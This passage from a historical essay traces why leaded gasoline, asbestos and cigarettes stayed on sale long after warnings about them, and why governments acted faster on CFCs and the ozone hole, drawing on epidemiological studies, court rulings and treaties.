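A fifth claim, about proof, supported the others. At the 1925 conference Kehoe had promised that Ethyl would stop selling the fuel as soon as anyone showed an actual hazard. Anyone who wanted action therefore had to find people the fuel had made sick. If they found only people with lead in their bodies, Kehoe could answer that everyone had some.

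Kehoe had good evidence for that answer. In 1925 he had reported lead in the feces of men from Columbus, Ohio, where nobody sold leaded gasoline. David Edsall, the dean of Harvard's school of public health, insisted that healthy people rarely had any and that Kehoe must have made a mistake. But Kehoe was right that nearly everyone carried lead. The government's chemists then found small amounts in ten of their own laboratory's staff, none of whom had any known exposure.

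Kehoe had no measurements of people before they were exposed to lead, so he had no baseline for judging change. The men from Columbus had not used leaded gasoline, but they had lived all their lives among lead pipes, lead paint and the smoke of lead smelters. So their lead levels, though typical of Americans in 1925, were not necessarily natural.

### Patterson's clean samples

Clair Patterson, a geochemist at the California Institute of Technology, came to the problem by accident while trying to work out the age of the Earth from meteorites. Uranium decays into lead at a known rate, so the amounts of the two metals show how old a rock is, but his samples kept picking up lead from the air, the water and even his own hair. He had to develop much stricter ways of keeping a laboratory clean, which let him see that earlier researchers had mistaken modern contamination for the natural level of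 lead.

Patterson concluded in a 1965 paper that the air of the northern hemisphere contained about 1,000 times as much lead as it naturally would. Later studies of Arctic ice and deep-sea sediment supported him, finding far less lead in layers from before the industrial revolution than in recent ones.

This undid Kehoe's first claim and weakened the others. If people had evolved with very little lead, the small amounts everyone carried were no sign that the body could cope with them. The volunteers Kehoe treated as unexposed already carried lead, so his experiments compared people who had some lead with people who had more. Patterson called the threshold "an ill-defined opinion unsupported by any evidence," but he had no direct evidence of harm at ordinary levels either. His measurements showed that people's exposure to lead was far above natural levels, but not how much it harmed them.

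Kehoe, one of the reviewers of Patterson's article, called Patterson "woefully ignorant" and recommended publication so that other scientists could demolish the argument. Patterson lost research funding, and Kovarik reports that oil-industry members of a Caltech board pressed for his dismissal.

### Lead in children's teeth

Herbert Needleman, a psychiatrist and pediatrician, studied whether the threshold held for children. Blood shows mainly recent exposure, but teeth store lead for years, so Needleman and his colleagues collected baby teeth from more than 2,000 first- and second-graders in two towns near Boston. Their 1979 study compared 58 children whose teeth had high lead levels with 100 whose teeth had low levels. None of the children had been ill enough to be diagnosed with lead poisoning.

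The children with high levels of lead in their teeth scored about four points lower on an IQ test and did worse on tests of attention and language. The researchers examined 39 other factors, such as the parents' education, and none explained the difference. Teachers, who did not know the lead levels, also rated the behavior of 2,146 pupils. Problems such as distractibility became steadily more common as lead levels rose, even among children well below the highest levels.

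The study couldn't show whether the lead in a child's tooth came from gasoline or paint, and because the researchers only observed children, they couldn't be sure they had accounted for every difference between families. The comparison may also have understated the harm, because the low-lead children had absorbed some lead too. Bridbord and Hanson (2009), in *A Personal Perspective on the Initial Federal Health-Based Regulation to Remove Lead from Gasoline*, point out that virtually every American child then had more than 10 micrograms of lead per deciliter of blood, the level that later caused concern. Researchers could not identify the effects of such low levels until the phase-out had produced children with less lead in their blood.

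In 1982 a scientist who worked with the lead industry accused Needleman of manipulating his data, but advisers to the Environmental Protection Agency eventually dismissed the charge. A second inquiry, through the National Institutes of Health, began in 1991 at the suggestion of a law firm that represented Ethyl, and it also cleared him. Meanwhile, other researchers had found similar effects in children in several countries.

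### Converters, courts and Algeria

The American phase-out began before Needleman published, and partly to protect catalytic converters rather than children. The Clean Air Act of 1970 required deep cuts in three pollutants in car exhaust other than lead. Carmakers planned to meet the limits with catalytic converters, which clean exhaust by passing it over platinum, and lead ruins the platinum. The EPA therefore required nearly lead-free gasoline for the new cars. General Motors, which had sold its share of Ethyl in 1962, now needed lead removed from the gasoline its new cars would use.

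Older cars could have kept burning leaded fuel until they wore out, so Bridbord, a young doctor, and Hanson, who was in his first full-time job, drafted a separate EPA rule to cut the lead in their gasoline on health grounds. Industry resisted, and so did others in the government. The health department wrote that there was "no firm evidence" of harm to the public, and some specialists feared the campaign would draw money away from removing lead paint. An oil embargo had also made any change to gasoline politically risky.

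Bridbord and Hanson based their case on a range of newer studies, including evidence of lead in the dirt and dust near busy roads, where children played, rather than on Patterson's work. They thought he was probably right, but his results did not show how much harm a given amount of lead in gasoline would do, and the industry had spent years attacking him.

The EPA issued the health rule in December 1973, after an environmental group won a court order forcing it to decide. Ethyl sued, and a panel of judges struck the rule down in January 1975. The full court restored it in March 1976, holding that the law allowed the EPA to act as a precaution without first proving actual harm, which was close to what Aub had asked for in 1925.

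Catalytic converters alone would probably have removed lead from gasoline, but slowly. Ten years after they appeared, 40 percent of the gasoline sold in the United States was still leaded. The EPA cut the permitted amount of lead sharply in 1985 and again in 1986, and from 1996 the law banned leaded fuel in road vehicles.

Most of Europe had stopped selling leaded gasoline by 2000, and 25 African countries agreed on a phase-out in 2001. Algeria, the last country to sell it for cars, stopped in July 2021, almost a century after the first sale. *Relation of blood lead levels and lead in gasoline*, a review of the evidence, credits a partnership led by the United Nations with the phase-out. Small airplanes with piston engines still burn leaded fuel, and the American ban also exempted racing cars, farm equipment and boats.

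### Did the experts of 1925 act reasonably?

The seven committee members have a good defense. Measuring lead in the body was very hard, and Aub said his group had needed months to learn how to recover it from bone. The committee used public money and blind tests, and accurately reported what it saw. Even the critics were thinking mainly of adults with recognizable poisoning. The committee presented its report in January 1926 at a meeting that adopted it unanimously, with both Hamilton and Grace Burnham, a labor advocate who had demanded proof of safety, present.

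The decision to let sales resume is harder to defend. Even with the instruments of the time, people could know that lead accumulates and that two years of exposure is a short time. The committee itself wrote that longer use might cause "chronic degenerative diseases of a less obvious character." Edsall had said in May 1925 that it would be safe to continue only after careful and prolonged study, but in January 1926 he signed a report based on seven months' work.

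One delegate had argued in 1925 that scientists could not study the effects of a fuel nobody was selling. Emerson replied that they could test it in selected garages without returning it to general sale. Such a trial might well have missed the effect on children, but it would have kept exposure small during the study and given the companies a reason to develop the alternatives. The delegate's argument does not excuse the companies, which told the public that no substitute existed while discussing several in private.

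The committee wrote that the investigation "must not be allowed to lapse" and urged the government to ask Congress for money to continue it. But independent research then stalled for about forty years.

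## Why did asbestos and cigarettes outlast the evidence against them?

A shortage of independent research helps explain why leaded gasoline lasted so long, but it can't explain why asbestos and cigarettes did. British government inspectors measured what asbestos did to factory workers' lungs in 1928 and 1929, and large studies in Britain and the United States linked cigarettes to lung cancer in 1950. Britain still allowed some uses of asbestos until 1999, and cigarettes remain legal almost everywhere.

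### Scarred lungs

In 1898 Lucy Deane, one of Britain's first women factory inspectors, reported that asbestos dust was injuring workers and that its particles looked jagged, like glass, under a microscope. The European Environment Agency counts this as the first clear and credible warning about asbestos. *The Precautionary Principle*, Kazan-Allen's review of the agency's book, includes later warnings, such as that of Montague Murray, a doctor who told a government committee in 1906 about an asbestos worker with badly scarred lungs.

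Factory inspectors surveyed the asbestos industry in 1910 and 1911 without finding a serious hazard. By early 1928 they knew of only two deaths that doctors had linked to asbestos dust, and one of those workers also had tuberculosis, which can scar the lungs by itself. Then they learned of an asbestos worker in the hospital with scarred lungs and no other disease that could explain the scarring. A doctor and an engineer from the inspectorate spent the next two years finding out whether the case was isolated.

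*Report on Effects of Asbestos Dust on the Lungs and Dust Suppression* (Merewether and Price, 1930) gives results for 363 workers who handled pure or nearly pure asbestos. It excludes 11 others whose earlier jobs in dusty trades might have harmed their lungs.

| Years in the industry | Workers examined | Workers with scarred lungs | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–4 | 89 | 0 | 0% |
| 5–9 | 141 | 36 | 26% |
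| 10–14 | 84 | 27 | 32% |
| 15–19 | 28 | 15 | 54% |
| 20 or more | 21 | 17 | 81% |

The disease became much more common with time in the industry, but most workers had not been there long. Among 775 workers at several factories, 62 percent had worked with asbestos for less than five years, and only 17 people had done so for 20 years or more. If the rates in the table held for all 775, about 94, slightly less than one in eight, had scarred lungs. A manager could therefore see mostly healthy people, even though four out of five of the longest-serving workers had damaged lungs.

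Even these figures are probably too low. All but one of the people Merewether and Price examined were at work that day, so their sample left out workers who had died or become too ill to continue. The early disease was also easy to miss, because lungs have a lot of spare capacity and workers became short of breath only once the scarring had used it up.

*Too little too late*, a history of the regulations that followed, gives other reasons for the late discovery of asbestos disease. Dust researchers had concentrated on silica, which causes a similar disease. According to an official report of 1928, inspectors had also already pressed factories for better ventilation, which must have prevented some early cases.

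Merewether and Price noticed that spinners, who breathed less dust than most other asbestos workers, took longer to fall ill. They inferred that controlling the dust would delay the disease and eventually almost eliminate it. Regulations in 1931 required ventilation in the dustiest factory processes, but did little for people who handled asbestos after it left the factory, such as the men who insulated ships and boilers. World use of asbestos grew fivefold over the next three decades, to 2.5 million tons a year.

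### Cancer among miners, neighbors and insulators

In the mid-1930s doctors began to report lung cancer in people who had died with asbestosis, and in 1943 Germany made such cancers eligible for compensation. Skeptics replied that doctors were more likely to perform autopsies on unusual cases, so autopsy records could exaggerate the link. Richard Doll, a British epidemiologist, avoided this problem in 1955 by starting with a group of workers and counting their deaths.

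Doll followed 113 men who had worked for at least 20 years in dusty parts of an asbestos factory. According to *Asbestos, Smoking and Lung Cancer*, 39 of them had died, compared with 15.4 expected from national death rates. Eleven had died of lung cancer, compared with 0.8 expected, and all eleven also had asbestosis. The factory's owner, Turner & Newall, tried to stop Doll from publishing.

Doll also thought the danger had fallen among men who had spent less time in the old, dustier conditions. But men who joined after the 1931 regulations had worked with asbestos for barely 20 years when the study ended, so many of their cancers might not yet have appeared. Irving Selikoff, an American doctor, later made a similar objection to Doll's research at the factory, saying the men needed at least 30 years of follow-up.

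The evidence on mesothelioma came from South Africa. In February 1956 J. C. Wagner, a pathologist, examined the body of a 36-year-old mine laborer and found a large, jelly-like tumor filling the right side of the chest. A colleague in Kimberley, near a large asbestos-mining area, was puzzled by similar tumors in patients whose doctors had suspected tuberculosis. *Diffuse Pleural Mesothelioma and Asbestos Exposure in the North Western Cape Province* (Wagner, Sleggs and Marchand, 1960) described 33 cases. Twenty-eight of the patients had some connection with the asbestos fields, and four had worked with asbestos elsewhere.

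The link was not obvious, because the patients included housewives, farmers, an insurance agent and an accountant. Wagner and his colleagues found it by asking where each of them had lived and worked. The accountant had lived in Kuruman, a town in the asbestos fields, until he was seven. His only known contact with asbestos after that was auditing the books of an asbestos mine. He died in 1957, in his mid-thirties.

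Wagner and his colleagues had no comparison group and relied on what patients and relatives remembered. Their evidence was still convincing because the tumor was so rare. Pathologists in Johannesburg had examined 10,000 lungs over five years without finding another case. When a disease is this rare without the exposure, even a few dozen patients can reveal the cause, and a delay of 30 years matters less. In London, Newhouse and Thompson (1965) then found signs of asbestos in 30 of the 47 mesothelioma patients whose lung tissue or sputum they could examine. Even so, South African asbestos production did not peak until 1977, according to *The Association between the Histological Subtypes of Mesothelioma and Asbestos Exposure Characteristics*.

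Insulation workers had fairly light exposure because they worked with asbestos only some of the time and their materials were often just 2 to 20 percent asbestos. In *Asbestos Exposure and Neoplasia* (1964), Selikoff, Churg and Hammond used union records to trace all 632 men who belonged to two New York-area insulation workers' locals at the end of 1942. They counted deaths that occurred at least 20 years after each man first worked with asbestos.

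| Period | Deaths from all causes | Expected | Deaths from cancer of the lung or its lining | Expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1943–47 | 28 | 39.7 | 6 | 0.8 |
| 1948–52 | 54 | 50.8 | 8 | 1.4 |
| 1953–57 | 85 | 56.6 | 13 | 2.0 |
| 1958–62 | 88 | 54.4 | 18 | 2.4 |

In the first five years the insulators died less often than other American men. Epidemiologists now call this the healthy worker effect. Seriously ill people rarely hold physically demanding jobs, so a group of workers starts out healthier than the public. Anyone who had looked only at total deaths in 1947 would have concluded that insulation work was good for people. There had been only six cancer deaths, though that was already far more than expected.

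Selikoff and his colleagues didn't know how much the dead men had smoked. They estimated that if all of them had smoked at least a pack a day, lung cancer would have killed them at about 3.4 times the national rate. The actual rate was 6.8 times the national one, so smoking alone could not explain the excess.

### Deaths from past exposure

The 12 insulators who died of asbestosis had first worked with asbestos an average of 45.8 years earlier. A man who died in 1960 had typically started around 1914, so his death was evidence about conditions in the trade when he was young. A country's death toll from asbestos therefore cannot show whether its workplaces are safe now.

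In Britain, mesothelioma deaths have closely followed past asbestos exposure. *Past and current asbestos exposure and future mesothelioma risks in Britain* reports an average of 62 asbestos fibers per milligram in lung tissue samples from men born from 1940 to 1944, and 11 in samples from men born from 1960 to 1964. Mesothelioma deaths before age 50 fell by a similar proportion between the two groups, from 184 per million men to 35. The younger men started work after British industry had begun to give up asbestos.

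Latency also made it harmful to wait for more evidence. Kazan-Allen cites a Dutch estimate that asbestos would cause 52,600 victims in the Netherlands between 1969 and 2030. A ban in 1965, five years after Wagner's paper, would have spared about 34,000 of them. The country banned asbestos in 1993.

Iceland banned nearly all asbestos in 1983, and Norway did so in 1984. Italy followed in 1992, Germany in 1993, France in 1997 and Britain in 1999, and a ban across the European Union took full effect in 2005. Several large producers waited longer, including South Africa (2008), Brazil (2017) and Canada (2018). Kazan-Allen reports that when Chile decided on a ban, Canada's prime minister telephoned Chile's president to ask that the ban not become law. Russia still mines asbestos, and India still imports it, largely for cement roofing.

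In the United States, the EPA banned most asbestos products in 1989, but a federal appeals court, the Fifth Circuit, struck the rule down in 1991. It held that the agency had too little evidence and had not properly considered less burdensome measures. Congress strengthened the law in 2016, and in March 2024 the EPA banned the remaining uses of chrysotile, or white asbestos, the only kind that American companies still imported. *No Standing, Asbestos Ban Stands* (Gelman, 2026) explains that these uses included brake parts, gaskets and the diaphragms in some chlorine plants, and that companies got between several months and several years to stop. The Trump administration planned to reconsider the rule but dropped the idea in July 2025.

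On November 19, 2026, the Fifth Circuit dismissed every challenge to the EPA's 2024 asbestos rule, so the ban stands. Judge Engelhardt wrote in *Texas Chemistry Council v. EPA* (2026) that none of the challengers had standing, the right to sue that comes from showing a concrete injury, and did not consider whether the rule was sound. Chemical industry associations thought the ban went too far, while unions and health groups thought it left too many people unprotected. According to Gelman, the steelworkers' union described thousands of exposed workers but did not name any. Firefighters pointed out that they had twice the usual rate of mesothelioma, but the court found their claim of increased risk too vague. People whose exposure may harm them in 30 years will often have this problem in court, because they cannot yet show an injury.

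The World Health Organization estimates that asbestos at work kills more than 200,000 people a year, a toll that mostly reflects conditions decades ago. The Asbestos Disease Awareness Organization, a campaign group, puts the US toll at about 40,000 a year, a figure that the law firm Ogletree repeats. Such estimates depend heavily on how many lung cancers are attributed to asbestos.

### The evidence against cigarettes

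Deaths from lung cancer in England and Wales rose from 612 in 1922 to 9,287 in 1947. Some doctors thought better diagnosis explained most of the increase, while others blamed car exhaust, dust from tarred roads or tobacco. *Smoking and Carcinoma of the Lung* (Doll and Hill, 1950) compared 709 lung cancer patients in the London area with 709 patients who had other diseases, matched by sex, age and, in most cases, hospital.

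Of the 649 men with lung cancer, only two (0.3 percent) had never smoked, against 27 (4.2 percent) of the 649 men in the comparison group. The difference looks small because almost every man of that generation smoked, so researchers had few unexposed people for comparison, as with lead. Doll and Hill therefore also compared light smokers with heavy ones. Among the men who smoked, 26 percent of the cancer patients smoked 25 or more cigarettes a day, against 13.5 percent of the comparison group. Doll and Hill estimated, very tentatively, that people who smoked this much had about 50 times the risk of non-smokers.

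In their 1950 study of lung cancer patients, Richard Doll and Austin Bradford Hill considered whether cancer might cause smoking and rejected the idea, because the patients had started smoking long before they fell ill. They also could not think of anything that would lead people both to smoke and to develop lung cancer decades later. But they reported, oddly, that smokers who inhaled seemed to be at no greater risk than those who did not. The statistician Ronald Fisher, a paid consultant to British tobacco manufacturers, later emphasized this result and suggested that a gene might cause both the habit and the disease.

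Most cancer researchers were not persuaded. Doll told Cancer World (2017) that they advised the British health department to take no action because they were unsure what the result meant.

In 1951 Doll and Hill then sent a questionnaire about smoking to every doctor in Britain. About 40,000 gave usable answers, and the researchers recorded how they died over the following years. Because the doctors described their habits before falling ill, a cancer diagnosis could not distort their memories. By 1956 the heaviest smokers among the men were dying of lung cancer at more than 20 times the rate of non-smokers. After 50 years the relative risk (the smokers' risk divided by that of non-smokers) was about 8 for men who smoked fewer than 15 cigarettes a day, 14 for those who smoked 15 to 24, and 25 for those who smoked more. The 1950 estimate of 50 was too high, but the conclusion was right. Continuing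 smokers died about ten years younger than men who had never smoked.

### More research, please

In December 1953 Ernst Wynder and his colleagues in the United States reported that they had painted tar from cigarette smoke on the backs of mice and that many of the mice developed cancer. Newspapers and magazines across the country covered the story, and tobacco shares fell. That month the heads of most of the big American tobacco companies met at the Plaza Hotel in New York and hired a public relations firm, Hill & Knowlton.

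On January 4, 1954, tobacco companies published "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers" in more than 400 newspapers. They wrote that they accepted an interest in people's health as "a basic responsibility, paramount to every other consideration in our business." They said they believed their products were not injurious and promised to pay for research into tobacco and health. The committee they set up to fund the research, later called the Council for Tobacco Research, spent roughly $300 million over four decades.

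Ethyl had already taken the position in 1925 that only proof of harm should stop sales. The cigarette makers went further by paying scientists to do more research. Much of this research was good, but a lot of it concerned other possible causes of cancer, such as genetics and viruses. Even a sound study of inherited cancer in mice could help a spokesman say that scientists were exploring many possible causes. Because every study leaves some questions open, the companies could always ask for more proof. They dismissed statistics as mere association and said that mouse skin was not human lung. Newspapers that wanted both sides of the story could quote the companies' scientists, and this gave smokers a reason to keep smoking if they wanted one.

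An executive at the tobacco company Brown & Williamson described the strategy of casting doubt on the evidence in a 1969 memo, writing "Doubt is our product." It is harder to say how much delay the strategy caused. Cigarette consumption per American adult fell in 1953 and 1954, then recovered and peaked in 1963. Other factors may have contributed to the recovery, since the companies were also promoting filter cigarettes as safer, many smokers were addicted, and many doctors smoked and doubted the evidence independently of the campaign by Hill & Knowlton, the industry's public relations firm.

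In 1964 the U.S. Surgeon General published a report concluding that cigarette smoking caused lung cancer in men. The tobacco industry could veto any of the ten experts before they were appointed to write it. The average male smoker had about 9 to 10 times a non-smoker's risk of the disease, and heavy smokers had at least 20 times. Congress required a mild warning on packs from 1966 and banned cigarette advertising on television and radio from 1971.

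In 1964 the Surgeon General's advisory committee called smoking a habit rather than an addiction, and no Surgeon General's report described nicotine as addictive until 1988. Brown & Williamson's top lawyer had written privately in 1963 that nicotine was addictive and that the company was in the business of selling it. The company did not give the committee the research the lawyer relied on.

### Thirty years behind

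Alan Lopez, Neil Collishaw and Tapani Piha published a model in 1994 that divides the spread of smoking in a country into four stages. They based it on the experience of rich countries.

| Stage | Smoking | Deaths from smoking |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fewer than 20% of men smoke, and very few women | Too few to notice |
| 2 | Smoking among men climbs to a peak of 50–80%; more women start | Reach about 10% of men's deaths |
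| 3 | Smoking falls among men; it peaks among women and then begins to fall | Reach 25–30% of men's deaths and about 5% of women's |
| 4 | Smoking keeps falling in both sexes | Peak at 30–35% of men's deaths, then fall; women's deaths keep rising to 20–25% |

Deaths from smoking peak at least thirty years after smoking itself does. In the second stage of a smoking epidemic, most men smoke and few have died of it, so smoking looks fairly safe while it is spreading fastest. In the third stage, deaths climb steeply even though men have started to quit. In the United States, cigarette consumption per adult peaked in 1963, but men's death rate from lung cancer did not peak until about 1990, and women's peaked roughly a decade later.

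The delay also helps explain why lung cancer deaths had grown much faster than tobacco consumption in the 25 years before 1950, which puzzled Doll and Hill. They wondered whether better diagnosis or arsenic in insecticides was responsible. Better diagnosis probably played a part. But the people who died in the 1940s had often taken up cigarettes around the time of the First World War, so the deaths should be compared with smoking at that time.

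The model is less reliable for women outside rich countries. In China, for example, most men once smoked but few women ever did. Lopez and others revised the model in 2012 and recommended that countries track men and women separately.

### Did smokers know what they were choosing?

The tobacco industry's best defense was that smokers had chosen a risk they knew about. Cigarette packs had carried warnings since 1966, and the press had covered the link to cancer since at least the early 1950s. Tobacco companies made this argument in court for decades while telling the public that nobody had proved the link.

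The evidence on what smokers understood is mixed. In 1954 Gallup polls, about nine in ten Americans had heard that smoking might cause lung cancer, but only about four in ten believed it. In the 1980s the economist Kip Viscusi analyzed a survey in which people estimated how many of 100 smokers would get lung cancer. Smokers' average answer was 37, well above the true number. Viscusi concluded that smokers, if anything, overestimated the danger.

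The psychologist Paul Slovic objected that a guess about 100 strangers reveals little about how people see their own risk. In other surveys, smokers tended to think they were less likely to get cancer than the average smoker. Young smokers also underestimated how long they would smoke. Among American high school seniors who smoked daily, only about 5 percent were certain they would be smoking in five years, but about three-quarters still smoked seven to nine years later. Most smokers start before they turn 18, and about nine in ten smokers in a later four-country survey said they would not have started if they could live their lives again.

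Many smokers had a rough idea of their cancer risk but not of how hard it would be to quit. The argument that smokers chose the risk is reasonable for an adult who started after the warnings. It is much weaker for a fifteen-year-old, and it does not apply to a child who breathes their parents' smoke.

### Who could be blamed?

Asbestos lasted because it was useful and hard to see. By the early 1960s it had more than 3,000 industrial uses, and many of them left it inside walls, pipes and ceilings, where people nearby didn't know about it and where much of it remains. Shipyards and builders wanted a cheap material that didn't burn, and they bore little of the cost when a worker fell ill decades later. But few customers were attached to asbestos, so companies could give it up without a fight once they had good substitutes and faced lawsuits. Cigarettes have lasted because smokers are addicted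 and a government that bans cigarettes has to take them away from millions of voters, even though cigarettes have no industrial use and every smoker knows when he is smoking.

Asbestos companies could hide the danger mostly by keeping quiet. In 1935 Sumner Simpson, the president of one company, wrote to a lawyer at another, Johns-Manville, that "the less said about asbestos, the better off we are." In 1949 a Johns-Manville doctor recommended not telling workers that their X-rays showed asbestosis until they became disabled. Cigarette makers could not keep quiet after 1953, because their customers were reading about lung cancer in the newspaper, so they disputed the evidence.

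The signature effect of asbestos made it easier for victims to prove who had harmed them. If an exposure multiplies the risk of a disease by R, then out of every R cases among exposed people, one would have happened anyway and the other R − 1 are extra. The share of their cases caused by the exposure is therefore:

share = (R − 1) / R

If an exposure multiplies the rate of a disease by R, it causes a share (R − 1)/R of the exposed group's cases. For lung cancer in the heaviest-smoking British doctors, R was about 25, so smoking caused about 96 percent of the cases. In Selikoff's insulators R was 6.8, which gives 85 percent. For mesothelioma R is so large that the share approaches 100 percent. Heart disease has many other causes, and R for the doctors who smoked was only about 1.6, so smoking caused roughly 38 percent of their heart disease deaths. Smoking killed more of the doctors through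 heart disease than through lung cancer, but a smoker with heart disease would have trouble persuading a court that cigarettes were probably to blame. The formula gives only a group average, and it misses cases that the exposure brought on sooner but that would have happened anyway.

Mesothelioma deaths are fairly easy to count, but lung cancers caused by asbestos are harder. To estimate them, *Relative burden of lung and pleural cancers from exposure to asbestos* (Harris, D'Angelo and colleagues, 2020) analyzed 3.7 million men's deaths in England and Wales, calculated how many more lung cancers than expected each asbestos-exposed occupation had, and adjusted for smoking.

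In 1973 the Fifth Circuit upheld a verdict for Clarence Borel, an insulator with asbestosis and mesothelioma who had sued manufacturers for failing to warn him. Tens of thousands of other workers sued, and Johns-Manville filed for bankruptcy in 1982. Smokers and their families also brought hundreds of lawsuits between 1954 and 1994, but the tobacco companies paid no damages in any of them. The companies spent enormous sums on their defense, and jurors tended to hold smokers solely responsible for their illnesses. Difficulty in proving the cause can't be the main reason the suits failed, since a heavy smoker's lung cancer can be attributed to smoking almost as confidently as an insulator's can be attributed to asbestos.

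In 1994 Mississippi sued the tobacco companies for the cost of treating poor patients whom smoking had made ill. The companies could not argue that the state had chosen to smoke, as they had argued against individual smokers, and the state could use statistics to show its total costs without proving why any one patient had cancer. Other states followed. In November 1998 the four largest companies agreed to pay 46 states about $206 billion over 25 years, accept limits on advertising, close the Council for Tobacco Research and open millions of internal documents to the public.

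The World Health Organization's member states adopted a tobacco treaty in May 2003, fifty-three years after Doll and Hill's first paper. It commits governments to measures such as higher taxes, advertising bans and large pack warnings, and to protecting health policy from the tobacco industry's interests. More than 180 parties have joined. The United States signed it in 2004 but has never ratified it.

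## Why did governments act on CFCs so much sooner?

Governments acted much faster on CFCs than on tobacco. They agreed to limit the gases in September 1987, thirteen years after the first warning and before anyone could count the people the gases had made ill. Two chemists had worked out the danger before any instrument detected damage.

### How one chlorine atom destroys thousands of ozone molecules

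In the early 1970s the British scientist James Lovelock, who had invented a way to measure traces of CFCs, found that nearly all the CFCs ever released were still in the air. Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, chemists at the University of California, Irvine, set out to learn what would eventually happen to them.

Near the ground, almost nothing happens to CFCs. They barely dissolve in water, so rain does not wash them out, and they do not react with hydroxyl, the molecule that breaks down methane and many other gases. Ultraviolet light with wavelengths of roughly 175 to 220 nanometers can split them, but oxygen and ozone absorb that light high in the atmosphere. CFCs therefore drift upward for decades until, 20 to 40 kilometers up, they meet this light and it knocks off a chlorine atom. Two reactions follow:

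Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

In the first reaction, the chlorine atom takes an oxygen atom from ozone and leaves ordinary oxygen behind. In the second, it passes that atom to a free oxygen atom, which makes more ordinary oxygen. The chlorine comes out unchanged and can start again. The cycle stops when the chlorine takes a hydrogen atom from methane and becomes hydrogen chloride, but hydroxyl can release the chlorine again. By a common estimate, one chlorine atom destroys about 10,000 ozone molecules.

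Ozone blocks ultraviolet light with wavelengths below about 290 nanometers and weakens UV-B, the band from 290 to 320 nanometers (Rowland, 2006, *Stratospheric ozone depletion*). UV-B causes sunburn and contributes to skin cancer.

In June 1974, Molina and Rowland published their theory that CFCs could deplete the ozone layer. They calculated that if companies kept making CFCs at the same rate, the amount in the atmosphere would rise to 10 to 30 times its level at the time. They also warned that any ozone loss would keep worsening for a while after emissions fell, because gas already released would still be rising into the stratosphere. They noted that chemists knew essentially nothing about how chlorine might react on solid particles there, and these reactions later proved very important.

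### Spray cans

In December 1974 Molina and Rowland called for a ban on CFCs in spray cans, then the largest use of the chemicals. The United States accounted for nearly half the world's CFC consumption. *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (Sunstein, 2007), a legal scholar's comparison of the ozone and climate treaties, reports that Americans soon cut their purchases of aerosol sprays by more than half. In 1975 Johnson Wax, a maker of household products, announced that it would stop using CFCs in its sprays, and Oregon banned CFC sprays.

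The companies that made CFCs responded much as the lead and tobacco companies had. A senior executive at DuPont, the largest producer, told senators that the theory that CFCs damage the ozone layer was "purely speculative." The industry spent between $3 million and $5 million on research and asked for a delay of two or three years. DuPont said that CFC-related businesses employed more than 200,000 Americans. It also promised to stop production if credible research showed a significant threat, much as Ethyl had in 1925.

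U.S. officials acted on CFCs before harm was proven. Russell Peterson, who advised the president on the environment and had spent 26 years as a chemist at DuPont, said that "chemicals are not innocent until proven guilty." The head of the Food and Drug Administration weighed "negligible benefit" against "possible catastrophic risk," according to *How the Montreal Protocol Applied the Age-Old Philosophy of the Precautionary Principle* (Morris, 2021). In 1977 Congress let the EPA regulate any substance it could reasonably expect to damage the ozone layer and endanger health. The EPA banned CFCs in nonessential aerosols the next year.

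The aerosol ban caused little hardship, because people could easily do without spray deodorant that contained CFCs. Refrigerators, air conditioners and insulating foam were harder to change, and the campaign stalled there. In the early 1980s the National Academy of Sciences lowered its forecast of eventual ozone loss from about 16 percent to between 2 and 4 percent. In 1982 members of the American delegation to international talks said that they would not have banned aerosols in 1977 if they had known this. DuPont stopped funding its research on substitutes.

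Most European governments had never accepted the ban. Britain earned a lot of foreign exchange from CFCs, and one of its biggest companies, Imperial Chemical Industries (ICI), made them. By the mid-1980s, growing demand for CFCs in refrigeration, car air conditioning and foam had more than replaced the demand lost when Americans stopped buying CFC spray cans. In March 1985 governments signed the Vienna Convention, which recognized that ozone loss might be harmful but did not require anyone to cut CFCs. An observer could reasonably have expected then that governments would regulate CFCs as slowly as they had leaded gasoline.

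### Why NASA's satellite did not raise the alarm

Two months later Farman, Gardiner and Shanklin (1985), of the British Antarctic Survey, published *Large losses of total ozone in Antarctica reveal seasonal ClOx/NOx interaction*. Their station at Halley Bay had measured ozone since 1957, and by 1984 the total amount overhead in the Antarctic spring had fallen by about 40 percent. Modelers had expected a global loss of about 1 percent per decade, appearing first at an altitude of about 40 kilometers, where there is little ozone.

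A NASA satellite had been measuring ozone over Antarctica since 1978. Many textbooks say that its software discarded the low readings as errors, and that NASA found the hole in its old data only after the British had published. Bhartia and McPeters, two of the NASA scientists, dispute this in their first-hand account, *The discovery of the Antarctic Ozone Hole* (2018). The software did flag and set aside readings below 180 Dobson units (300 units, a fairly normal amount, would make a layer 3 millimeters thick at ground level). But when the readings for October 1983 came through in mid-1984, after NASA's usual processing delay of about nine months, the team noticed within hours that a great many had been flagged.

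The NASA scientists first suspected the satellite's instrument, so they compared its readings with those from a ground station at the South Pole. The station reported about 300 units, roughly twice what the satellite showed. According to RealClimate, a blog by climate scientists, the station was wrong because somebody had read the wrong channels on its instrument. The Halley data could have shown which reading was right, but the British had not sent them to the international archive. Jonathan Shanklin had written to NASA in October 1983 to ask whether the satellite saw low ozone too, but his letter went to a group that worked with balloons. Shigeru Chubachi, a Japanese scientist, had also reported unusually low values at a conference in 1984, but his report had little effect.

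Farman was less forgiving, saying in an interview years later that the software had flagged about 70 percent of the October data and that nobody was looking. Both accounts could be partly right, since NASA's scientists noticed the anomaly but didn't trust it enough to submit it to a conference until December 1984.

Scientists expected a tiny decline in ozone, which made them more likely to mistake a huge one for a broken sensor. A single low reading was also weak evidence, because satellites had recorded values near 200 Dobson units over Antarctica since 1970. Shanklin's graph of the lowest spring values in each year convinced Farman. The long record from Halley station supplied the baseline that Kehoe had lacked for lead.

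### A treaty before an explanation

Scientists still had to explain the hole. Farman and his colleagues blamed chlorine from CFCs. Others thought that winds were carrying ozone-poor air up from below, or that the solar cycle was responsible. In 1986 Susan Solomon and colleagues proposed that the chlorine explanation depended on clouds that form in the extreme cold of the Antarctic stratosphere. Chlorine locked up in harmless compounds could return to reactive forms on the surfaces of the cloud particles. Molina and Rowland had been unable to include this kind of chemistry.

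An expedition to Antarctica that year concluded only that chemistry "probably plays an important role." Negotiators signed the Montreal Protocol on September 16, 1987, without a settled explanation for the hole. The protocol required industrialized countries to halve their CFC production by the end of the century and restricted trade with countries that stayed out. Aircraft flew into the hole in 1987 to measure its chemistry, and just after the signing scientists reported finding chlorine monoxide there (the ClO in the reactions above), which was strong evidence that chlorine was destroying the ozone.

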